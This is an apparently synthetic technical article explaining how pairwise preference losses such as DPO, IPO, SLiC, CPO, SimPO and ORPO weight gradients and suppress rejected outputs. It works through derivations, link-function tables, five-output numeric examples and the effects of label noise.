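# How the form of a pairwise preference loss affects which model behaviors are suppressed

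## What is a pairwise preference loss, and what are its parts?

A pairwise preference loss is a training objective for language models that compares two outputs for the same prompt, one labeled better than the other. The loss falls as the model's probabilities shift toward the better output. Developers use these losses late in training, once a model already writes fluent text, to make its answers more useful or to stop it from giving answers they do not want. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, and many variants followed within about a year. The variants have similar formulas but differ in how they score an output's probability and how they turn the gap between two scores into a penalty. These two choices determine how strongly each training step pushes each output's probability up or down.

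### Probabilities over tokens and over whole outputs

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The probabilities sum to one, so a token can lose probability only if other tokens gain it. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit doesn't change them.

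An output (or response) is a complete text that the model can produce for a prompt. Its probability is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the prompt and the preceding tokens, so its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. The product shrinks quickly with length. If every token has probability 0.9, a particular 100-token answer comes up about once in 38,000 samples, and a 200-token answer about once in 1.4 billion. Some of the losses below therefore divide the log-probability by length.

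The simplest way to change these probabilities is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect good answers and train the model to make them more likely, with −log p(y) as the loss on each answer y. That loss has no term for answers the model should avoid. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset and tracked the probability of the dispreferred ones. Both probabilities rose, and the dispreferred answers sometimes became more likely than the preferred ones. A good and a bad answer to the same question share a subject, a vocabulary and a tone, so training that makes one more likely tends to make the other more likely too, even though the softmax lowers the probability of competing tokens at each position in the training text.

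*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem in machine translation. The models produced translations that were nearly right but omitted a phrase, and further training to imitate good translations gave them no signal that the omission was an error.

### Preference pairs

That signal comes from a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected output, the last two written w and l below, for winner and loser. The labels only rank the two outputs against each other. Xu and colleagues took three translations of each sentence (one from GPT-4, one from their own model and one by a human), scored them with two automatic evaluators, and labeled the best one chosen and the worst one rejected. They point out that the rejected translation may still be good. The loss is the same in safety training, where the rejected output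 may be something nobody wants the model to write at all.

Pairs also differ in where the texts come from. For some experiments in *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) sampled five answers per prompt from the model they were about to train, ranked them with a separate scoring model, and kept the best and the worst. Such pairs are on-policy, or close to it. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) also trained directly on about 64,000 human judgments of summaries from an earlier project's models. Those pairs are off-policy, so the model in training might rarely write either text.

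### From a reward objective to DPO

DPO came out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each output y a score r(y), to a set of preference pairs. They then adjust the language model p by reinforcement learning to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of r(y) over the model's own outputs − β × KL(p, p_ref)

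Here p_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) over outputs sampled from p. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that one can skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The argument starts from the exact solution of the RLHF problem. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, works through it line by line. Flip the sign and divide by β, and the task becomes to minimize the average, over the model's own outputs, of

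log [ p(y) / ( p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

If the denominator were a probability distribution, this average would itself be a KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when p equals the denominator. The denominator does not sum to one, but dividing it by its own sum Z repairs that and shifts the objective only by a constant. So the best model is

p_opt(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In words, the optimum is the reference model with each output's probability scaled up or down by its reward. Nobody can compute Z, which runs over every possible text. DPO avoids having to. Solving the last equation for the reward gives

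r(y) = β log( p_opt(y) / p_ref(y) ) + β log Z

and the usual model of human choice, due to Bradley and Terry, depends only on reward differences. It puts the probability that a rater prefers w to l at σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Both outputs answer the same prompt and share the same Z, so Z cancels. Put the model in training in place of p_opt, maximize the likelihood of the recorded preferences, and the DPO loss for one pair is

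−log σ( β log( p(w)/p_ref(w) ) − β log( p(l)/p_ref(l) ) )

The derivation applies only to the endpoint of training, and it assumes that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the language model can represent the optimum. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a toy case with three options and a model with one adjustable parameter. DPO ranked the options in the wrong order when one pair had ten times as many comparisons as the others, but not when the counts were equal. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, add that a partly minimized loss of this kind need not keep the KL divergence small, even though the exact minimum solves the KL-penalized problem. Real training runs stop well short of exact minima. Finding out which outputs a loss suppresses during training requires looking at its gradient.

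### The general form

Strip the derivation away and the DPO loss has a simple build: score each output, subtract, and apply a penalty to the difference. Most of its relatives share that build. With a few changes of sign and notation, it is the form that Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, use to compare them:

loss = f( s(w) − s(l) ) − λ log p(w)

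The contrast function s turns an output's probability into a score, for instance by taking its logarithm. The margin m = s(w) − s(l) is the score of the chosen output w minus the score of the rejected output l. The link function f, also called the convex function or the surrogate loss, turns the margin into a loss. An optional SFT term, weighted by λ, directly raises the chosen output's probability.

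Tang and colleagues treat the task as classification, where a pair counts as correct if its margin is positive. The natural loss would be the number of errors, but it is flat almost everywhere, so it gives training no direction to move in. The link function replaces this count with a smoother curve, and classical statistics offers several. The logistic curve from logistic regression yields DPO, the hinge from support vector machines yields SLiC, and the squared error from least squares yields IPO.

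The table shows how six common losses fit this scheme. Here n is the number of tokens in an output, and q = p^(1/n) is the output's length-normalized probability, the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

| Loss | Contrast function s | Link function f | Reference model | SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β log(p/p_ref) | logistic: −log σ(m) | yes | no |
| IPO | log(p/p_ref) | squared: (m − 1/(2τ))² | yes | no |
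| SLiC | log p | hinge: max(0, δ − m) | no | yes |
| CPO | β log p | logistic: −log σ(m) | no | yes |
| SimPO | β log q | logistic, shifted: −log σ(m − γ) | no | no |
| ORPO | log(q/(1 − q)) | logistic: −log σ(m) | no | yes |

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) introduced IPO (identity preference optimization) in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* because they worried that DPO overfits when the recorded preferences are unanimous. IPO's squared link makes it a regression. In the rearranged form given in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), the target for log(p(w)/p(l)) is the reference model's value of the same quantity plus a constant, 1/(2τ). In practice, the name IPO covers two different losses. Yuan and colleagues note that TRL, a widely used software library, averages the log-probabilities over tokens when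 it computes IPO, which the original formula does not do.

SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) also appears in two forms. Zhao and colleagues apply the hinge to plain log-probabilities, with no frozen reference model in the loss. Tang and colleagues write every loss they discuss, including SLiC, with a ratio to a reference model. In the original, the SFT term acts on a separate target text, either a human-written summary or the best-ranked of the model's own samples. Later comparisons, such as the one by Meng and colleagues, simplify this by applying the term to the chosen output.

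CPO (contrastive preference optimization) was designed to use less memory and computation than DPO, which has to store two models and run both on every pair. Xu and colleagues replaced the reference model with a uniform distribution, which cancels from the margin because it gives every output the same probability. They then added an SFT term to keep the model close to the chosen translations. SimPO (simple preference optimization) also drops the reference model. Meng and colleagues score outputs by average log-probability per token, which is roughly what guides the model when it generates text, and require the chosen output to outscore the rejected one by a target margin γ.

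Yuan and colleagues leave ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) out of their table, but it would fit there. *RainbowPO* (2024) places it close to CPO. Both include an SFT term and need no reference model, but ORPO adds length normalization and uses odds, q/(1 − q), instead of probabilities. Unlike in CPO, the weight λ multiplies the preference term, not the SFT term, and Hong and colleagues set it between 0.1 and 0.25 for their three larger models. At λ = 0.1 the SFT term has ten times the nominal weight of the preference term, so ORPO is mostly supervised fine-tuning with a mild penalty.

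### Three factors in every push

Training lowers a loss by moving the network's parameters a small step against the gradient. For a loss of the general form, the chain rule gives the direction of that step. The link function contributes its slope at the current margin, the contrast function contributes its slope at each output's current log-probability, and the network contributes the gradient of each log-probability:

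step direction = link weight × [ contrast weight of w × ∇log p(w) − contrast weight of l × ∇log p(l) ] + λ ∇log p(w)

The link weight is minus the slope of f at the margin, −f′(m), and the contrast weight is the slope of s with respect to log p. For DPO, the link weight is σ(−m) and the contrast weight is β, which reproduces the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived. Other sources multiply the two weights together. Yuan and colleagues write one number for each output and add the SFT slope to the chosen output's number. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, calls such numbers gradient coefficients. For SLiC, the survey gives a coefficient of 1 for the chosen output and −1 for the rejected one while the hinge is active, and it gives the SFT weight as the coefficient for the target text. Keeping the two weights separate makes it easier to see what each design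 choice does.

The link weight is a single number for each pair, shared by both responses, that determines how much the pair influences training. Under the logistic link, the weight is near 1 for a pair with a large negative margin and near 0 for a pair with a large positive margin, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Hinge and squared links weight pairs differently. Rafailov and colleagues report that removing the weight from their method could make the model's text degenerate.

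Each output in the pair has its own contrast weight, and the output with the larger weight gets the harder push. When the contrast function is log p or log(p/p_ref), the weight is the same constant for both outputs. The reference model is frozen, so it doesn't change this weight and can affect the push only through the margin, and hence the link weight. SimPO normalizes by length, which makes the contrast weight β/n for an output of n tokens, so a 50-token output has four times the weight of a 200-token one. Log odds give more weight to an output that is already likely under the model.

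The designer of the loss does not choose the remaining part, ∇log p(y). It has one entry for every parameter in the network and describes how to change them to make y more likely. Because outputs share these parameters, a step that lowers one text's probability also changes the probability of similar texts, sometimes including the other text in the pair.

The SFT term is outside the bracket, so the link weight does not multiply it. It keeps raising the probability of the chosen output no matter how large the margin gets.

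### A five-output example

To compare the losses by hand, suppose a model can produce only five outputs for some prompt. The chosen output, A, has probability 0.30, and the rejected output, B, has probability 0.02. The other three, C, D and E, have probabilities 0.60, 0.05 and 0.03, and do not appear in any training pair. As in real training, the rejected output is already rare, and most of the probability (0.68) is on outputs that the preference data do not cover.

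Each output can have its own logit, with a softmax across the five, as if each whole text were a single token. The logits can simply be the log-probabilities: −1.20 for A, −3.91 for B, −0.51 for C, −3.00 for D and −3.51 for E. The gradient of log p(y) then has an entry of 1 − p(y) for y's own logit and −p(k) for the logit of every other output k. For B, the entries are 0.98 for its own logit, −0.60 for C's, −0.30 for A's, −0.05 for D's and −0.03 for E's. Because the outputs share no parameters, similarity between texts has no effect unless it is added by hand.

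For CPO with β and λ both set to 1, the margin is log(0.30/0.02) = log 15, or about 2.71, and the link weight is σ(−log 15) = 1/16. Both contrast weights are 1, so the preference part of the loss pushes A up and B down with a coefficient of 1/16 each. The SFT term also pushes A up, with a coefficient of 1. A's total coefficient is therefore seventeen times B's, which means nearly all of the direct push goes to raising A rather than lowering B.

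### Three meanings of suppression

Whether that counts as a failure depends on what "suppressing B" means, and researchers use "suppress" and equivalent terms for different things.

At least in losses that score outputs by plain log-probability, the margin measures only how likely A is relative to B, so the loss can improve even when B becomes more likely. Suppose training raises the probability of A from 0.30 to 0.45 and that of B from 0.02 to 0.025. The ratio of A to B grows from 15 to 18 and the preference loss improves, but the model now writes B once in 40 samples instead of once in 50. Yuan and colleagues saw similar changes when they trained models on a summarization dataset. The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected outputs tended to move together, rising in some runs and falling in others. When the chosen output loses probability while the loss improves, the effect is called likelihood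 displacement.

B can become less likely in absolute terms, say from once in 50 samples to once in 5,000. This rate matters to anyone counting harmful answers in a deployed system, but none of the six losses in the table has a term for it. The SFT term pushes up the probability of the chosen output independently of the rejected one, but the rejected output enters all six formulas only through the margin.

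Suppression can also mean that the whole behavior disappears. B is only one text. If B is an insult and E is the same insult in other words, the two together start with a probability of 0.05, and reducing B's probability to zero still leaves E. The problem is much larger with real outputs, because an insult can be phrased in an enormous number of ways, each with a tiny probability, and the rate at which a user encounters the behavior is the sum of those probabilities. The training pairs contain only a handful of these phrasings. What happens to the others depends on how far the effect of training on those few carries over through shared parameters.

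## Which preference pairs does each link function keep pushing on?

A training pair can change the probability of similar texts only while it still updates the parameters they share. The link weight sets the size and direction of that update. A positive weight raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, a zero weight produces no update, and a negative weight shrinks the gap between them.

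### Link weights at four margins

Tang and colleagues list the logistic, hinge and squared links used by DPO, SLiC and IPO, respectively, and three links from the classification literature that had no counterpart among preference methods: the exponential link, the Savage link and a squared hinge, which they call the truncated quadratic. In the table, the hinge and squared links have a target margin of 1. For IPO, this requires multiplying the log-ratios by 2τ, which turns (m − 1/(2τ))² into a constant times (m − 1)², where the second m is the rescaled margin.

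| Link | f(m) | Link weight | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−m)) | σ(−m) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 if m < 1, else 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | (m − 1)² | 2(1 − m) | 6 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − m)² | 2(1 − m) if m < 1, else 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | e^(−m) | 7.39 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
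| Savage | 1/(1 + e^m)² | 2σ(m)σ(−m)² | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.004 |

The learning rate can absorb a constant factor, so the useful comparisons run along a row, not down a column.

Under the logistic link, a pair with a margin of −2 gets about 19 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 3. No pair's weight can exceed 1, though, so all badly misordered pairs get nearly the same weight. The exponential link has no such limit. A pair with a margin of −10 gets about 22,000 times the weight of a pair with a margin of zero, so a few such pairs can set the direction of a whole batch's update.

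The Savage weight peaks at about 0.30, near a margin of −0.7, and falls toward zero on both sides. The loss is (1 − σ(m))², the squared error of the probability σ(m) that the model implicitly gives to the recorded preference. That error can't exceed 1, so the loss curve flattens when the model is confidently wrong. The loss is convex only to the right of the weight's peak, although Tang and colleagues list it among convex losses.

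Which of these columns matters depends on the margin at which pairs start. DPO and IPO begin with a copy of the reference model, so every pair starts at margin zero, where its logistic weight is 1/2, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out. A pair reaches −2 only if training on other pairs moves it there. For losses on plain log-probabilities, the starting margin depends on the model's own probabilities. If a 200-token chosen answer and a 100-token rejected one both have probability 0.9 for every token, their margin is −10.5, where the exponential weight is about 38,000 and the Savage weight is about 0.00005.

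In the five-output example, the pair has a margin of 2.71 in plain log-probabilities. The hinge is flat at that margin, so SLiC's preference term does not push down the probability of B, even though the model writes B once in 50 samples.

### When every label agrees

The logistic weight never reaches zero. Suppose DPO trains on the five-output example with β = 1 and step size η. Each step raises A's logit by ησ(−m) and lowers B's by the same amount, so the margin grows by 2ησ(−m). At large margins this is about 2ηe^(−m), so the margin grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Ten times as many steps add about 2.3 to the margin, which cuts B's probability relative to A's by another factor of ten, with no lower limit.

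Azar and colleagues based their argument against DPO on this endpoint. If every rater prefers w to l, the Bradley–Terry model requires σ(r(w) − r(l)) = 1, which holds only if the reward difference is infinite. In the formula for the optimal model, p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)/Z, an infinite difference gives l probability zero for any β, so the KL penalty has no effect on where training ends up.

Small samples often produce unanimous records. If 80% of raters prefer w, three raters will all choose w about half the time, and a single rater's record is always unanimous. Azar and colleagues tested the argument on toy problems with three outputs and 18,000 training steps. When the labels formed a strict ranking, DPO put almost all the probability on the top output at every penalty strength they tried. In a second case, where one output never won a comparison, DPO drove that output's probability to zero.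 They expect this second case to be much more common in real data, where many outputs appear only once or a few times. They suggest RLHF is less affected because its reward model underfits such data and so never assigns infinite rewards.

The argument is right about the endpoint, but logarithmic growth approaches it slowly. Tang and colleagues reran the three-output ranking at β = 1 and found that the exponential and Savage links also end with all the probability on one output. They add that real preferences are almost never unanimous, and that all three links behave reasonably well when preferences are mixed. Whether the endpoint is a failure also depends on the rejected output. Driving the probability of a slightly worse translation to zero makes little sense, but zero is the goal for text that nobody wants the model to write, and a link that stops early leaves such text with some probability.

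### Links that stop at a gap

SLiC's hinge came from earlier work that ranked a model's samples by their similarity to a reference text. Zhao and colleagues replaced similarity with human preference and kept the hinge, with its margin δ set to 1. On plain log-probabilities, a pair then stops contributing to the loss once the chosen output is about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. Even with this cutoff, when they trained directly on labeled summaries from other models, the loss fell as expected but their model's summaries kept getting longer. They suspected that the off-policy texts caused this. Training on pairs sampled from their own model converged.

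IPO, which Azar and colleagues first posted in October 2023, came out of the overfitting argument. They start from a general objective:

average of Ψ(P) − τ × KL(p, p_ref)

P is the probability that a rater prefers the model's output to a comparison output, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. Choosing Ψ(P) = log(P/(1 − P)) gives RLHF and DPO when the Bradley–Terry model holds. With that function, a rise in P from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to Ψ as a rise from 0.50 to 0.91, and Ψ is infinite at P = 1. Azar and colleagues chose Ψ(P) = P instead, which caps the gain at 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect.

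The optimum of this objective fixes the value of h, the difference between the two outputs' log-ratios to the reference model. To estimate it from data, they use every labeled pair twice, once in the recorded order with a target of 1/τ and once in reverse with a target of 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives

½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + constant

which is IPO's loss and explains the factor of two in its target.

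In the five-output example, τ = 0.5 sets the target to 1, and training stops when the model writes B about once in 98 samples. With τ = 0.1, the target is 5, and training stops when the model writes B about once in 2,600 samples. So τ determines how rare the rejected output becomes. Under DPO with unanimous labels, β affects only how fast that output disappears.

IPO controls only how far a pair's probability ratio moves from the reference model's ratio. A pair can therefore reach zero loss while its order is still wrong, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* shows. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO keeps the ratio near the reference model's but does not keep either probability near its own reference value. For example, a target of 1 is met equally well if A falls to 0.03 and B to about 0.0007.

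Once a pair's margin passes the target, the squared link pushes it back down. If training on other pairs has carried this one to a margin of 3, IPO raises the rejected output relative to the chosen one. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) prove that for DPO and similar losses, giving a small weight to one more comparison in favor of w does not shrink w's score gap over l, at least near a strict minimum of the loss. Their proof doesn't cover IPO, where an extra comparison in favor of w pulls a gap larger than 1 back toward 1. It doesn't cover SLiC either, because the hinge has a kink. The squared hinge avoids the reversal because it is flat from the target onward, and it still weights misordered pairs by how wrong they are.

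### Near zero margin, most links look like IPO

Tang and colleagues compare the links by expanding each one around margin zero:

f(m) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)m + ½f″(0)m²

The slope f′(0) is negative, so the linear term rewards raising w relative to l. The quadratic term penalizes any change in the pair's probability ratio from the reference model's, in either direction. Completing the square turns the sum into a constant plus a multiple of

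(κm − 1)², where κ = f″(0)/|f′(0)|

This is the squared loss with β replaced by κβ. Every smooth link with positive curvature at zero therefore behaves like IPO while margins are small, and κ sets how strongly it holds the model to the reference. The squared, squared hinge and exponential links all have κ = 1. The logistic and Savage links have κ = 1/2, so DPO at a given β starts out like a squared loss with half that β, whose minimum is at a margin of 2.

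The approximation works well when raters are nearly split. If 55% of them prefer w, the logistic loss and its expansion both have their minimum at a margin of 0.2. With unanimous labels, the expansion has its minimum at a margin of 2, while the real loss keeps falling as the margin grows. At a margin of 3, the expansion gives DPO a weight of −0.25, which would shrink the margin, while the true weight is 0.05. The approximation fails for the hinge loss, as Tang and colleagues note. The hinge has no curvature at zero, so its expansion is a straight line with no minimum.

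Tang and colleagues' training runs on a summarization task also suggest that a link's behavior far from zero matters more than κ. At large, equal values of β, the squared and squared hinge links kept the model closest to the reference, the hinge came next, and the logistic, exponential and Savage links allowed the most drift. If κ alone determined drift, the exponential link would have matched the squared link, and the hinge would have allowed the most drift. The three links that did allow the most drift all have a weight that stays positive at every margin. They need a larger β to keep the model equally close to the reference, but the links performed similarly when β was tuned for each one.

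The quadratic penalty also covers only the outputs in the training pairs. In the five-output example, C, D and E don't enter it.

### When some labels are wrong

Raters disagree and make mistakes. If a fraction ε of the labels for a pair are reversed, the correct labels push the margin up and the reversed ones push it down. The two balance at the margin m where (1 − ε) times the weight at m equals ε times the weight at −m.

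| Link | All labels agree | 1 in 20 reversed | 1 in 5 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | no limit | 2.94 | 1.39 |
| Hinge | 1 or more | 1 | 1 |
| Squared | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Squared hinge | 1 or more | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Exponential | no limit | 1.47 | 0.69 |
| Savage | no limit | 2.94 | 1.39 |

If even one label in twenty dissents, DPO's logistic link stops pushing at a finite margin m, where σ(m) equals the share of raters who chose w. The Savage link stops at the same point. A loss is called proper if its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true frequency. *Principled Foundations for Preference Optimization* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO is one case of a general recipe that combines a proper loss with a model of how people choose. In the simplest version of the recipe, the link is convex and strictly monotonic, and its slope is at most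 1 in absolute value. Like the logistic link, it therefore gives each pair a capped weight that never changes sign. The wider framework also allows non-convex losses.

The table assumes several labels for each pair. With only one label per pair, a flexible enough model can fit each pair separately, so every pair belongs in the first column, including the mislabeled ones. Label noise then limits the push only to the extent that similar pairs with conflicting labels push shared parameters in opposite directions.

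A mislabeled pair can end up at a large negative margin when training on similar, correctly labeled pairs pushes the model toward the opposite preference. At a margin of −3, its weight is 0.95 under the logistic link, 8 under the squared link, 20 under the exponential and 0.09 under Savage. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) analyze how far a small share of reversed labels moves the trained parameters in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*. As a mislabeled pair's margin becomes more negative, its influence levels off at a nonzero value under DPO and grows without bound under IPO. They propose Hölder-DPO, which multiplies the logistic weight by σ(m)^γ, with γ > 0, so that the influence falls to zero. The Savage weight also falls to zero, although Savage is not among the five existing losses they compare.

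Fujisawa and colleagues cite estimates that over 25% of the labels are inconsistent in Anthropic's widely used dataset of human preferences on helpfulness and harmlessness. Removing the labels their method flagged improved the results of several training methods.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, take a different route. They use links for which f(m) + f(−m) is a constant K, such as f(m) = σ(−m). With a fraction ε of labels reversed, the expected loss becomes

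(1 − ε)f(m) + εf(−m) = (1 − 2ε)f(m) + εK

so the noise rescales the loss but leaves its minimum in the same place, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. The weights of such a link are equal at m and −m. One reversed label at −3 cancels one correct label at 3, whereas under the logistic link it would take about 20 correct ones. The price is that noise no longer gives the margin a stopping point. With f(m) = σ(−m), training keeps pushing toward the majority's choice however many raters dissent, which brings back the endpoint that worried Azar and colleagues.

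### How much weight should the worst pairs get?

A loss that stops pushing on badly misordered pairs can fail to correct the model when the labels are right. A large negative margin can mean that a rater made a mistake, or that the model strongly favors an output it should not produce. Pairs of the second kind most need correction in safety training, but the margin alone is not enough to distinguish them from rater mistakes.

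*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each preference label a reliability between 0 and 1. With suitable settings, the reliability is 1 when the model orders the pair as labeled and drops to 0 when the model misorders it by more than a threshold. At 0, the formula equals the loss for the opposite label. If the model strongly preferred a harmful answer, the loss would therefore treat the label against it as an error, and training would reinforce that answer.

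Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, argue for the opposite shape. They train classifiers to score positive examples above negative ones, which leads to the same kind of pairwise loss. They find that training can stall in regions where severe errors are common but do little to improve the model. In a batch where every pair violates the margin, the hinge weights all pairs equally, so the update depends only on the average gradient of each class. The logistic weight levels off on the worst pairs, the exponential weight concentrates on a few of them, and the squared link still gives weight to pairs that are already well separated. Of the five links they compare, only the squared hinge gives easy pairs no weight and weights the rest in proportion to their error. Experiments on 16 image and text tasks support this account, but none involve preference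 tuning. The squared hinge also puts unbounded weight on misordered pairs, the same property that makes IPO so sensitive to reversed labels.

Some losses reduce the weight on easy pairs faster than the logistic link does, without cutting it off completely. *ξ-DPO* (2026) measures each gap relative to the size of the scores, so −1 and −3 count as just as far apart as −10 and −30. It then reduces the weight of pairs whose gap exceeds the target, but not to zero.

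Evidence from language models gives less support to the idea that pushing on easy pairs is wasted effort. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, built a family of losses that share DPO's ideal optimum and differ only in how they weight pairs. Rewritten in terms of the margin, the link weight of their preferred version is

(e^(−(1+λ)m) + e^(λm))/4

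The weighting equals 1/2 at margin zero, like DPO's. When λ is positive, it rises again at large positive margins, so the loss pushes harder on pairs the model already orders confidently as their margin grows. Kim and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dataset and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the dataset's preferred ones. Their version won 57.0% of the comparisons and DPO won 48.5%. Its answers were also more varied. As λ rose from −0.5, where the weighting is close to DPO's, both measures improved up to a point. All the losses in this comparison used the same β and learning rate, so part of the gain may come from those settings suiting one loss better. The win rate measures the quality of typical answers, so it doesn't show how often the model still produces a rejected one.

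## How does the contrast function divide the gradient between common and rare outputs?

Both outputs in a pair share one link weight, so only the contrast function can weight one output's gradient more heavily than the other's. Its shape determines whether a rejected output that the model rarely writes gets full weight or almost none.

### The slope for a single token

Take one token with logit z and probability p, and write R for the sum of the exponentiated logits of all the other tokens. Then p = e^z/(e^z + R), and a small increase in z changes p at the rate p(1 − p). By the chain rule, a contrast function s(p) changes at the rate

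ds/dz = s′(p) × p(1 − p)

For log p, s′(p) is 1/p, so the slope is 1 − p. For raw probability, s′(p) is 1, so the slope is p(1 − p). For log odds, the slope is exactly 1, because the odds p/(1 − p) equal e^z/R, so their logarithm is z − log R, and R doesn't depend on z. The table also includes the negative inverse probability, −1/p, as an extreme case.

| Contrast function | Slope in z | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 |
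|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, log p | 1 − p | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| Log odds, log(p/(1 − p)) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Raw probability, p | p(1 − p) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| Inverse probability, −1/p | (1 − p)/p | 0.11 | 1 | 9 | 999 |

With log-probability, the gradient on a token's logit is largest for rare tokens but never exceeds 1. A token with probability 0.001 gets ten times the gradient of a token at 0.9, but only 11% more than a token at 0.1. With log odds, the gradient is the same for all tokens. With raw probability, it is largest for tokens near 0.5 and very small for rare ones, about 250 times smaller at 0.001 than at 0.5.

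Lowering a rare token's logit z by a fixed amount removes a roughly fixed percentage of its probability. Lowering z by 0.1 reduces a probability of 0.001 to about 0.0009, a loss of almost 10%, but reduces a probability of 0.9 only to 0.891, a loss of about 1%.

These slopes describe one token on its own. Where the chosen and rejected outputs first differ, their two tokens share a softmax, so the difference of their log-probabilities equals the difference of their logits, and its slopes are 1 and −1 whatever the probabilities. The same holds in the five-output example, which treats each whole text as one token. Before the link weight is applied, plain log-probabilities push A's logit by 1 and B's by −1, log odds push them by 1.31 and −1.03, and raw probabilities push them by 0.22 and −0.03. In real text, the two outputs have different contexts after they first differ, so the slopes in the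 table apply to each later token separately.

### ORPO's factor grows with probability

ORPO applies log odds to q, the geometric mean of an output's token probabilities. Its contrast function is log q − log(1 − q), and the slope with respect to log q is

1 + q/(1 − q) = 1/(1 − q)

This factor is 1.1 at q = 0.1, 2 at q = 0.5 and 10 at q = 0.9, so it amplifies the push on outputs that are already likely under the model. Hong and colleagues derive the same factor, but they write that it amplifies gradients when the likelihood is low, which is the opposite of what the formula implies. *RainbowPO* supports the formula by showing that ORPO's preference term is close to a length-normalized DPO loss without a reference model when the chosen output is only slightly more likely per token than the rejected one. In that loss, 1/(1 − q) for the rejected output replaces β.

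The geometric mean matters because whole-output probabilities are tiny. If a 100-token answer has probability 0.9 at every token, q is 0.9 and the factor is 10. The probability of the whole answer is about 0.00003, which would give a factor of 1.00003. Odds ratios and probability ratios are nearly equal at such small probabilities, so without the geometric mean, ORPO's preference term would be almost the same as CPO's with β = 1.

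Averaging also limits how evenly ORPO pushes. For a one-token output, the factor 1/(1 − q) cancels the 1 − p in the slope of the log-probability, leaving a constant slope of 1. In a longer output, all tokens share one factor but their slopes differ, so ORPO raises the total push on likely outputs without evening out the push among their tokens. For example, if an output has three tokens at probability 0.99 and one at 0.1, its q is 0.56 and the shared factor is 2.3, but the rare token still gets 90 times the push of each common one.

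### Do probability ratios separate outputs too sharply?

Hong and colleagues chose odds because they expected probability ratios to suppress rejected outputs too strongly when the same training run also has to teach the task. They drew 50,000 pairs of numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, treated them as values of q, and compared the difference in log odds with β times the difference in log-probability, for β = 0.2 and β = 1. The log odds differences spread more widely, with a theoretical standard deviation of about 2.6, compared with 1.4 for the scaled log-probability differences at β = 1 and 0.3 at β = 0.2.

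They argue that a given margin produces the same logistic loss under either score, so the two outputs have to be pushed further apart to reach that margin under the score with the narrower spread. If the chosen output has q = 0.6 and the target margin is 3, the rejected output's q has to fall to 0.030 with log-probabilities at β = 1, but only to 0.069 with log odds.

Much of this difference comes from scale. Setting β to about 1.8 would give log-probability differences the same spread as log-odds differences. The remaining difference in shape matters mainly when both outputs are likely. Between q = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the log-probabilities differ by 0.12 and the log odds by 0.81. Between q = 0.02 and q = 0.01, the differences are 0.69 and 0.70, respectively.

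In a training comparison on UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with AI-rated answers, the probability ratio quickly drove the rejected outputs' average log-probability per token below −4 (a q of about 0.02). The odds ratio did so only after the model had overfitted. Both runs used the same hyperparameters, so the difference could come from the shape of the odds, their larger scale, or both.

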